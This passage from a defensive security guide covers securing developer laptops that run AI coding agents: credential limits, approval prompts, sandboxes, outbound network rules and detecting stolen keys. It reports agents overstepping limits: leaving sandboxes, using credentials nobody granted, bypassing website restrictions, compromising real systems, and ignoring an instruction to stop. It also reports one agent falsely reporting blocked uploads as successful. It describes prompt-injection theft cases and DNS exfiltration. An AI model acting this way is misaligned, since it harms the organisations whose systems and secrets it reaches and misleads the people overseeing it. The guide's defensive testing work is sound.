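Newer models are clearly better. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too few to matter. Ordinary customers can use Mythos 5.2 only as Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.

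Test awareness makes the figures harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour. Test awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox six times as often. The true rate for Mythos 5.2 could still be higher than 3.1%.

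Most tasks on a staff laptop have a legitimate solution, so agents there should face this situation less often than in the test. But if a company's agents met 1,000 tasks in a year that had no legitimate solution, each with a stray credential within reach, then at a rate of 3.1% they would use a credential that nobody had given them about 31 times.

Agents have also done this outside a sandbox. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* details two that involved access tokens. In one, Mythos 5 used tokens that a local government's online map sends to every visitor's browser, and so reached data that the government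 charges for. In the other, while an Anthropic researcher was using it for ordinary work, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying, using a token that the agency's public dashboard gives to any visitor.

These tokens were in plain view, and Anthropic considers the harm minimal. The same behaviour would be much more serious on a laptop with a permanent cloud key in a forgotten settings file. Anthropic classes most of the cases as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. It says many began with unclear or impossible tasks.

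More serious incidents came to light in July, when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found two recurring problems in the models' behaviour. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

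An organisation can reduce the pressure on an agent that lacks access by telling it to stop, report what is missing and name the person to ask. But an agent can get even a clear instruction wrong. In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form and submitted it several times anyway, because it expected another confirmation page. Removing every credential that the agent isn't supposed to use is more reliable. The developer's own GitHub login is the first to remove, because an agent that can read it can get around the limits on its own account.

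### Approval prompts

Organisations often try to cover the remaining risk by having the agent ask a person before it acts. Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

#### How often people catch a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.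 The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automatic check reviews each action before Claude Code carries it out. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code then looks for a safer way or asks the user, and it goes back to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%).

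Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding routine approval prompts to an automatic check adds little protection.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the product. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and a developer may take more care with a live system. This less easily explains why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts.

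#### How often the automatic check fails

The check's error rate depends heavily on what it has to judge. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites earlier figures from Anthropic in which the check missed 17% of real cases where Claude had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 ordinary actions a day would have two blocked by mistake. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has since tested the check with attacks written to defeat it. The share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the check.

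The check does worse on ambiguous cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or the possible damage was not. The check missed far more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not review file edits. This matters for staff laptops because agents often make this type of mistake. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and the check caught it choosing a cloud role with full administrative control.

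An automatic check is a better default than a prompt for every command, but it still lets through roughly one clearly dangerous command in nine. The agent still needs a narrow token to limit the damage when the check is wrong. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

#### Which actions deserve a prompt

A person is more likely to read a prompt that appears twice a day than one that appears two hundred times. Prompts should therefore be reserved for rare actions that are hard to undo:

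- merging code into the main branch or releasing software;
- changing or deleting production data;
- creating a credential or widening a permission;
- sending files or messages outside the organisation;
- installing an extension that is not in the private catalogue.

The agent does not need approval to read project files, run tests or upload to its own branch. Some actions should be blocked with no option to approve them. Claude Code's check, for example, never approves sending secrets to an outside address, and an administrator can add to the actions it always refuses.

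People also pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work, but they show that people are reading the plans. A developer who sees "change the invoice calculation, then deploy it to production" can object to the deployment before the agent has started.

Wherever possible, the permission prompt should come from the service that carries out the action, because users often switch off the agent's own prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. A user can't skip GitHub's review rule this way, so in the bug-fix example a person still makes the one decision that matters, whether to merge the change, whatever the settings on the laptop.

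### Government guidance

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. According to HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, the guide's concerns include unintended agent behaviour, unclear event records, and privilege creep, which is the gradual build-up of permissions. Incidents that Anthropic disclosed from July onwards have supported the concern about unintended behaviour. Separate agent accounts help with unclear records because they let staff tell from a log whether an agent or a person acted.

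The bug-fix token comes close to what NIST wants for agents' credentials, because the broker requests it for one task and it works only at GitHub. But it is still a bearer token, so GitHub would accept it from a thief for up to an hour. Tying the token to a key held in hardware would prevent this at services that support it.

Privilege creep is already visible in how people use agents. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allow any Python script, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. During the regular inventory, an administrator can collect these rules and delete the broad ones, and can also remove any permission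 that an agent's account hasn't used in the past month, because with a broker in place it takes only a minute to grant one again.

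## Restricting the files and network an agent can reach

A narrow GitHub token limits what an agent can do on GitHub, but the agent can still open a forgotten key file on the laptop and send it to a stranger. A sandbox can block both the reading and the sending. The operating system enforces the sandbox while a program runs, so it works the same way whether the agent has made a mistake or an attacker has misled it.

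### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to another computer. The kernel checks what the user's account may do. A sandbox adds stricter rules for one program and every program it starts, so an agent can't escape them by writing a script and running it.

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which gives a command its own restricted view of the disk. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that Cursor instead uses two Linux kernel features directly. Landlock limits access to files, and seccomp blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

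Suppose the agent runs the invoicing software's tests inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic documents these limits:

- **Files.** The tests can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Even there, they can't change the files that define MCP servers or hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically), because Claude Code starts those outside the sandbox.
- **Processes.** Any program that the tests start has the same limits.
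- **Network.** The tests have no direct connection. Their only way out is a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, which runs on the laptop outside the sandbox and checks the name of each site against a list. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user about each new site.

The file rules restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole disk, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no list of credential locations, so an administrator has to block each one or turn on a setting that hides the user's folders outside the project. On the sample laptop, the setting would hide the Kubernetes configuration and any forgotten key. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a sample Codex profile that goes further, hiding the whole disk except the project and the files that common tools need.

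Claude Code's proxy can also hide a credential behind a placeholder, as a credential broker does, but the real secret stays on the laptop.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox, and needs no approval in the mode that skips prompts. An administrator can deploy settings that turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid these retries. Developers can still use their own settings to list commands that always run outside the sandbox, and administrators cannot lock that list centrally, so the inventory should include it. Sandboxes have also had flaws that let programs escape, so they need patching like any other security software.

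### Four places to run an agent

An organisation can keep the agent on the laptop and use the agent's built-in sandbox, or move the agent into a container, a virtual machine or a remote machine. A container is a packaged environment with its own files and programs that shares a kernel with other containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel.

| Place | Isolation | Cost | What developers lose |
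|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, built-in sandbox | Covers the agent's commands only | Very little set-up | Docker, most database clients and some command-line tools fail inside it |
| Container | Covers the agent, its MCP servers and most editor extensions, but shares a kernel | Docker, and an environment that somebody maintains | Mac and Windows programs, and easy access to other software on the laptop |
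| Virtual machine | Covers the same programs, with a separate kernel | Memory, start-up time, and a second operating system to patch and monitor | Some speed, and easy access to other software on the laptop |
| Remote machine | Keeps the agent off the laptop | A subscription or servers, and trust in whoever runs them | Offline work, and direct access to local files and devices |

An attacker can break out of a container through a flaw in the shared kernel, but breaking out of a virtual machine requires defeating the software that runs it, which usually offers much less to attack. *SideKernel* (2026) cautions that Seatbelt is harder to rank, as it shares the laptop's kernel but enforces detailed rules inside it. On Macs and most Windows laptops, Docker runs its containers inside a small virtual machine, so the kernel they share isn't the laptop's own.

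For credential theft, what is shared with the container matters more than the kernel, since none of the thefts described so far relied on a kernel flaw. A container that can read the developer's whole home folder protects none of the credentials stored there. VS Code also shares the developer's Git login with its containers by default, which would put the GitHub token back within the agent's reach.

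Haugland says Cursor rejected virtual machines on Macs because of their start-up time and memory use, and rejected containers because they run only Linux programs. Virtual machines built for servers start much faster. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports a start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a minimal design that many hosting companies use. gVisor, a middle option between containers and virtual machines, puts an extra layer between a container and the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that in a healthcare company's agents, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for an answer from the model, and made sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. A project that reads thousands of small files would probably slow down more than those agents did.

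A virtual machine also hides an agent's activity from security staff. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The customer's security software shows the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

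Remote machines can be designed to keep secrets away from the agent. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the GitHub token outside the agent's machine, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex provides secrets only during setup, removes them before the agent starts, and then keeps the agent offline unless the customer allows internet access. However, another company holds the code and the transcripts, and Cursor's October breach began with transcripts held by a supplier.

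After the steps in the earlier sections, a thief could still use two of the sample laptop's credentials the next day, the open vault and the coding agent's login. If the developer moves the editor and agent into a virtual machine and leaves the vault outside, malicious code in that machine can copy only the agent's login. Claude Cowork keeps the user's login outside the virtual machine too and gives the machine a limited token for one session, so malicious code there cannot copy the login.

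The built-in sandbox is a sensible minimum for everyone. Agents that work unattended need a container or virtual machine, and so do developers who regularly try unfamiliar code or extensions.

### What runs outside the sandbox

An agent's built-in sandbox covers only part of what the agent does. The table shows what the four main products confine.

| Agent | Inside the sandbox | Network access by default | On Windows |
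|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands and the programs they start | Asks about each new site | Only inside WSL2, the Linux system that Windows can run |
| Codex | Local commands | Off | Has its own Windows sandbox, with a weaker fallback version |
| Cursor | Commands the agent runs | Off | Inside WSL2 |
| Zed (an editor with a built-in agent) | The agent's terminal and web-fetching tools | Off | Only inside WSL |

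Anthropic states that local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. OpenAI says that Codex's permission profiles cover local commands, and that MCP servers, app connectors and browser use have separate controls. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* and Zed also describe limits on the agent's own actions. None of the four products' restrictions cover the editor or its extensions.

Suppose the developer's MCP server for the ticketing system receives a malicious update. The administrator has blocked sandboxed commands from reading the Kubernetes configuration and allowed them to reach only two websites. The MCP server runs outside the sandbox, so it can still read that file and send it anywhere.

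The agent's own tools can also bypass the sandbox settings. In Claude Code, blocking commands from a folder doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it, and the list of permitted sites doesn't apply to the web-fetching tool. An administrator has to add permission rules for those tools too.

One remedy is to run the whole agent inside a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a free tool still in preview, can apply the same limits to Claude Code, its MCP servers and its hooks, or confine a single MCP server. Claude Code must be able to write to its own settings folder, so a malicious server could leave a hook there that runs without limits the next time somebody starts Claude Code outside the sandbox. To prevent this, the administrator should block writes to the files that define hooks and servers.

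The runtime doesn't cover the editor, but a container can cover most of the editor's extensions. When VS Code opens a project in a container, it runs most extensions there and keeps interface extensions on the laptop. An extension's publisher decides which kind it is, so a malicious publisher could make its extension run on the laptop. Running the entire editor in a virtual machine keeps every extension off the laptop.

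Some MCP servers have to run outside the sandbox. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local servers inside its virtual machine, then moved them out because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated, and sometimes needed programs on the laptop. For servers outside the sandbox, the organisation has to rely on its allowlist and on giving each server a narrow credential. The laptop's controls don't cover remote MCP servers, and with some products the AI company's service connects to them, so the traffic never passes through a firewall on the laptop.

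### Outbound network rules

According to Hsu, the malware in Nx Console sent out what it stole through ordinary encrypted web traffic, GitHub's API (the interface that programs use), and DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses.

A program can send stolen data through DNS by putting it in the name it looks up. In `k7f2.attacker.example`, for instance, `k7f2` is a piece of the stolen secret. The laptop's usual DNS server doesn't know the address, so it passes the request to the server responsible for `attacker.example`, which the thief runs. The thief receives that piece even though the laptop never connects to the thief's server. A firewall that permits only certain addresses often doesn't block this, because programs need DNS to find the permitted addresses.

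| Route | Rule that blocks it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic to the thief's server | Force all traffic through a proxy that permits only listed sites | Data sent to a listed site |
| GitHub's API | Permit only the organisation's own accounts, and give the agent a token that can't create repositories | Data written to a repository the token can change |
| DNS | Let only the proxy look up names, and only after it has checked them against the list | Very little |

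GitHub is the hardest site to restrict because developers need it, but anyone can open an account there. A proxy that filters only by domain name can't distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's. Many other services that accept uploads, including cloud storage and chat tools, have the same problem.

An agent can leak data through an approved address, as Anthropic discovered in Claude Cowork. The product's virtual machine could reach only addresses on an allowlist, which included Anthropic's own API because the product needs it to work. An outside researcher put a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account, and the proxy enforcing the allowlist let them through because the API was on it. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability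 grant", because it permits everything the site can do. It fixed the problem with a proxy that reads the traffic and accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

An organisation can do something similar for GitHub with a proxy that decrypts the traffic. For enterprise customers whose staff use company-managed accounts, the proxy can add a label to each request that tells GitHub to refuse any other account. This doesn't help when a thief uses the victim's own token, as Shai-Hulud 2 did when it published what it stole in new repositories under its victims' accounts. A thief couldn't do that with the token for the invoicing bug, because it works in only one existing repository.

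These rules have to cover whichever program does the stealing. Claude Code's proxy would not have received the traffic from Nx Console, which was running in the editor. A company can hardly restrict a whole laptop to a short list of sites, because staff use it to browse the web. It can run the editor and the agent in a restricted container or virtual machine and leave the browser outside.

Decrypting traffic also fixes a smaller weakness in Claude Code's built-in proxy, which normally trusts the site name a program supplies. Anthropic warns that malicious code may be able to name a permitted site while connecting to a different one.

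### What sandboxes achieve in practice

The most widely quoted results on sandboxing measure how often agents interrupt their users. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, and Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither company describes how it made the comparison. Fewer prompts help with approval fatigue, but these figures don't measure whether sandboxing prevents theft.

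In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly request to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop such a theft, because the instruction came from the user and looked legitimate. It did not report repeating the test with those limits in place.

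*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) did make that comparison. The researchers gave a coding agent small programming tasks and planted instructions in the files it would read, telling it to send out a secret or alter a protected file. Each run used a new fake secret, and the researchers counted what reached two servers of their own instead of relying on the controls' logs. They ran each task twice, for a total of 14 attack runs in a pilot and 36 in a larger set.

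| Controls | Harmful runs, pilot | Harmful runs, larger set | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Sandbox, plus a helper that forwards requests to an approved service | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a filter that looks for lines from the secret file | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

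The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but also every harmless task that needed the network. The helper restored those tasks but also let secrets out through the approved service, as Claude Cowork's allowlist had. The filter missed an attack in which the agent sent the secret's value without the label in front of it. In a small follow-up, a rule that accepted only one expected message blocked both attacks. Its first version also rejected the harmless uploads because a line break in them was written differently, and a corrected version let them through.

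The study tested one small model on tasks the researchers wrote themselves, so it can't show how often a sandbox would stop a determined attacker. But the trade-off in the table should be much the same with a better model, because an agent can leak a secret over any connection it can use to send a report.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much these restrictions reduce productivity. It tested 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. Under the strictest rules, the agents worked without administrator rights, could write only to a few folders and could reach only 205 listed domains. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible, but only one of them because of the network rules alone.

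On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone reduced it to 66.9%. Adding the file and network limits and a tighter lock on privileges reduced it by the other 1.8 points. Many agents on staff laptops already run without administrator rights, so their loss may be closer to 1.8 points. However, the tasks were designed for an unrestricted machine, and the policy let agents read any file. Hiding credentials would restrict agents further, but it should rarely affect tasks that don't use them.

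Blocked agents rarely gave up. They built missing tools from source or kept trying until time ran out, which explains much of the extra cost. Haugland saw Cursor's agents repeat the same blocked command, and found that they recovered much better once the error message included the restriction that had blocked it. Organisations that write their own sandbox rules should include the restriction in their error messages too, along with how the agent can request access.

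### An acceptance test

A team can check its own settings in an afternoon, using a long random string as a dummy secret. The test only checks whether the string gets out, so the team doesn't need a canary credential, which is a fake secret that raises an alarm when anyone uses it.

1. Put a dummy secret in the user's home folder and another in a project folder. Use new strings for each attempt, so that a late arrival doesn't confuse the results.
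2. Set up a web server that isn't on the permitted list, a domain whose DNS requests the team can log, and a GitHub account outside the organisation.
3. Run each attempt in the table below with the controls off, to confirm that it works. An attempt that fails without a sandbox can't show that the sandbox blocked it.
4. Turn the controls on and ask the agent to make its attempts. Then run a small MCP server and a private editor extension, written for the test, that read the dummy and send it out.
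5. Record what arrived at the server, in the DNS log and in the GitHub account.
6. Check that ordinary work still succeeds, such as running the tests and uploading to a branch.

The expected results are for Claude Code with its sandbox on and its other settings unchanged.

| Attempt | Expected result | Control that would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's command reads the dummy in the home folder | Succeeds | A rule against reading that folder |
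| Agent's command sends the project's dummy to the web server | Fails unless the user approves the site | A locked list of sites, which removes the choice |
| Agent's command puts the dummy in a DNS lookup | Fails | Already blocked |
| Agent's command sends the dummy to the outside GitHub account | Succeeds if GitHub is on the list | A proxy that checks the account |
| MCP server reads and sends the dummy | Succeeds | A sandbox around the whole agent, with file and network limits |
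| Editor extension reads and sends the dummy | Succeeds | A container or virtual machine that holds the extension but not the dummy, with a network list |

The agent may refuse to send the string, which leaves the sandbox untested. The `codex sandbox` command avoids this by running any chosen command under Codex's limits without involving the model. In Claude Code, the tester should ask the agent to run the exact command, because commands that a person types at its shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The tester should also ignore the agent's account of what happened. In Singh and Srinivasa's follow-up, the first version of the rule blocked four uploads, and the agent reported each one as successful.

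The team should repeat the test after every major update to the agent or the operating system. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents' sandboxes can fail silently inside containers, so that commands run without limits. Davidovich and colleagues guarded against this by testing every restriction before each run and discarding any run in which a check failed. A company can do the same on a smaller scale with a start-up script that tries to read a blocked file and reach a blocked site, and launches the agent only if both attempts fail.

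## Noticing that a secret has been stolen or misused

A sandbox can fail without warning, and it does not protect copies of a key stored outside the laptop, on a supplier's servers or a researcher's own machine. An organisation therefore also has to notice when somebody else uses its credentials, which METR did not do for three weeks.

### Three weeks of unnoticed use at METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, a server rented from AWS. The server held a key to METR's account for public AI models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet, behind a Google login. An AI model had written the page's code, and the login check failed open, meaning it let everyone in when it broke. The fault gave no warning, and the page stayed open to the public for several days.

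METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After getting the model key from an agent, the attacker added an SSH key to the server as a way back in, then spent three weeks using up free credits worth about $600,000.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

1. Its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of tokens, and tests of unreleased models produce many odd errors about usage limits. Most of these errors don't reflect high usage, so staff were used to them.
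2. Its usage dashboard did not show every user the requests that the AI company had refused for exceeding the key's rate limit.
3. METR was not paying for the tokens and could not cap the key, so no budget set a ceiling.

Staff eventually realised that no evaluation had caused the increase. This would have been easier to notice if each evaluation had its own key, because any use of a key after its evaluation ended, however small, would have been suspicious.

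METR has added spending alerts, started monitoring for unusual use of keys, and extended its logs of database queries and API usage. It also worked to remove "noise" alerts. Removing them matters as much as adding new alerts, because the first reason METR lists is that people had learned to ignore warnings.

### The records to collect

An organisation needs five kinds of record.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
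|---|---|---|
| Extension installs and updates | Which laptops received a poisoned version, and when | Skills that somebody copied into place, and whether the malicious part ran |
| Programs that the editor or agent starts | A secret scanner running from a hidden folder, or an editor opening the password manager's tool | Code that reads files from inside the editor without starting another program |
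| Agent transcripts | What the agent read and ran, and what instructions it received | Anything an extension does by itself |
| Outbound connections | Data going to an unfamiliar server, or an unusual number of DNS lookups | Theft through a site that staff also use |
| Logs of the services that the credentials open | The time, network address, program and action for each use of a credential | A theft that the thief has not yet followed up |

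The second Shai-Hulud attack shows how the records complement each other. According to Expel's *Stories from the SOC*, the malware downloaded a secret scanner called TruffleHog, saved it in a hidden folder and searched the user's whole home folder. It then used any cloud credentials it stole to query the cloud providers' secret stores. A record of started programs would show the scanner, and the cloud logs would show the queries. The outbound connections would show much less, because the malware communicated through GitHub. Tracebit, which sells canary credentials, lists several other attacks that sent stolen data through GitHub and concludes that network monitoring alone is not enough.

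Security software on the laptop can catch this kind of malware. Red Canary's *Bun and done* reports that the company detected the worm many times among its customers in the hours and days after it appeared on 24 November 2025. But detection hours later is too late for a token like the Nx contributor's, which the attacker used within a minute.

Once a thief has copied a credential to another computer, only the service logs can show its use. An organisation that can collect just one kind of record should therefore collect those logs, starting with the services at the top of its ranked credential list.

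The records also need protection from the attacker. In the April 2025 break-in at Grafana Labs, as at Nx, the attacker deleted records of automated jobs to hide evidence of the attack. Palo Alto Networks warns that thieves with a privileged account can switch off logging and usage alerts. Each laptop and service should therefore send its records promptly to a separate store that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. The store should raise an alarm when a source stops sending records.

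### Canary credentials

To make a canary credential for AWS, the defender creates a real key with no permissions and watches for any request made with it. AWS lets any valid key make one harmless request, asking whose key it is, and thieves' tools often send it to check whether a key works. The check succeeds, but the defender can then see that somebody has stolen the key, and which address and program sent the request.

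Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how canary tokens, decoy credentials that trigger an alert when used, exposed a theft of the monitoring software company's secrets in April 2025. An attacker exploited a flawed automated job on GitHub, took the secrets it could reach and tested them with TruffleHog. One was a canary, so Grafana Labs received an alert at once and contained the intrusion within minutes. It had put one canary among the secrets shared by all its repositories and others in individual repositories, so it could also tell from the alert where the attacker had got in.

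TruffleHog recognises some free canary keys without contacting AWS, so those keys raise no alarm. Before relying on a canary product, an administrator should run TruffleHog on one of its canaries and check that the alert arrives.

#### Where to plant them

GitGuardian recommends the places that credential-stealing malware searches first, such as .env files, the AWS credentials file and the settings of GitHub's command-line tool. On the sample laptop, the developer could plant four:

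- an AWS key in the AWS credentials file, under its own profile name such as "administrator", so that the developer's ordinary commands never pick it up;
- a key in a project's .env file, which the developer keeps out of the shared repository;
- an item in the password vault;
- a key inside the virtual machine that runs the agent, because malicious code there cannot see the other three.

The vault canary is the most valuable, because a thief who copies everything in the open vault may leave no other sign. Each canary has to be different so that an alert can be traced to the exact place where that canary was stored. Its name should also resemble those of real secrets. Grafana Labs suggests `AWS_API_CREDS` rather than `CANARY_TOKEN_AWS`.

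Canaries need upkeep, because staff replace laptops and delete files they don't recognise. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), a promotional article about GitGuardian's canaries, says a canary that disappears unnoticed is worse than none because the team believes it is still protected. Since June 2026, GitGuardian's product has planted canaries through the system that manages company computers, and it replaces any that somebody deletes.

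#### Thieves who never test the key

A canary raises an alert only when somebody uses it, so it can miss a theft for weeks if the thief doesn't try it. Tenable, a security company, reports that on 13 April 2026 a monitoring firm found, in data stolen by malware, a GitHub credential and a session cookie belonging to an employee of the software company Red Hat. The firm saw them again on 15 May. Attackers first used the credential on 1 June, 49 days after the first sighting.

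Many thieves test the credentials they steal. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon watched attackers' agents check stolen AI keys and add the working ones to a shared pool. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool for security testing with AI agents. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026) reports that all 59 test runs of ARTEX in AWS touched a canary, most within five minutes. Tracebit built the test itself and has an interest in the result.

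*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian researchers pointed the agent ARTEX at a simulated repository containing nine credentials. ARTEX began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials, and found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. But the model declined to use them, so canary credentials in that repository would have raised no alarm.

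A thief may also have no reason to try new keys. In May 2026 Grafana Labs was attacked again, through the TanStack packages. It replaced the credentials it believed were exposed but missed one. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the thief began copying repositories at 13:28 UTC on 14 May. The security team found out 43 hours later, from an extortion demand at 08:30 on 16 May. By then the company had planted tens of thousands of canaries, yet the review mentions no canary alert. The thief already had a working login and wanted code, so the copying probably never involved a canary. An alert on any account that copies many repositories in a short time would cover this gap.

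Canaries can also catch an organisation's own agent using a credential that nobody gave it, which is hard to do with ordinary monitoring. If a blocked agent tries the decoy "administrator" key, it sets off the alarm, and its transcript will show why it tried the key.

### Two stolen keys in October 2026

For credentials in real use, an organisation needs alerts that distinguish a thief's requests from its own. The best data for designing them comes from the security company Wiz, which investigated a wave of break-ins at companies that host AI software. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows two customers' keys that thieves took from one of those companies. The keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Infobae gives later figures for the second key.

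| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes of the theft | Within 30 minutes of the theft |
| Following days | 14 to 120 requests a day | 14 to 120 requests a day |
| Start of heavy use | After four days | After seven days |
| Heavy use | About 800,000 requests in 30 hours | About 1.7 million requests in 13 hours |
| Average rate | 444 a minute | 2,179 a minute |

The first test of each of the two keys was a single request from a home internet connection, part of a one-minute sweep through keys stolen from several organisations. It tried Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Opus 5.5, which worked. Both keys then received small daily requests about a minute apart, which suggests that a single program was checking that they still worked.

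On the fourth day somebody tried the first key on a long list of models, one request each, from dozens of addresses. A few hours later a script looked up the account's usage limits, and heavy use began 22 seconds after that. About 90% of the requests succeeded before the key's owner stopped them. The second key had restrictions and seemed to end up in a resale pool, where one address made all 1.7 million requests, more than a million of which succeeded. At list prices, usage on the two keys cost more than $100,000.

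### When each alert would have fired

The table shows the results of applying four rules to the two keys. The volume rule sends an alert when a key's requests in any 24 hours exceed twice its normal daily number. Wiz does not give the normal daily number, so the table shows results for both 1,000 and 100,000, based on the assumption that the thieves sent requests at an even rate.

| Rule | First key | Second key |
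|---|---|---|
| Any use of a canary stolen and tested with the key | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Request from an address the key has never used | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
| Volume, if 1,000 requests a day is normal | Four days and 2 minutes | Seven days and under a minute |
| Volume, if 100,000 requests a day is normal | Four days and 3 hours 45 minutes | Seven days and 46 minutes |

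The volume rule misses the test and the daily checks, since even 120 extra requests add only 12% to a normal day of 1,000. It is still worth having because, at that normal volume, revoking the key within an hour of the alert limits the thieves to about 28,000 requests with the first key instead of 800,000, and about 132,000 with the second instead of 1.7 million.

Thieves who know about volume alerts can avoid them by keeping their requests small. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that checked stolen keys this way.

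#### Alerts on spending

The number of requests is a poor guide to their cost. In one case Google investigated, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million, or roughly $2 a request. Requests made with the two keys that Wiz followed cost roughly 4 cents each. An organisation should therefore set one alert on the number of requests and another on the money spent.

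A spending alert can't fire until the billing data arrives. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In about two days in February, thieves ran up charges of $82,314, or about $1,700 an hour. An alert set at $60 a day, ten times the normal level, would have fired after about two minutes with instant data. If the data lagged by eight hours, the charges would have reached nearly $14,000 before the alert fired.

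#### Alerts on unfamiliar addresses

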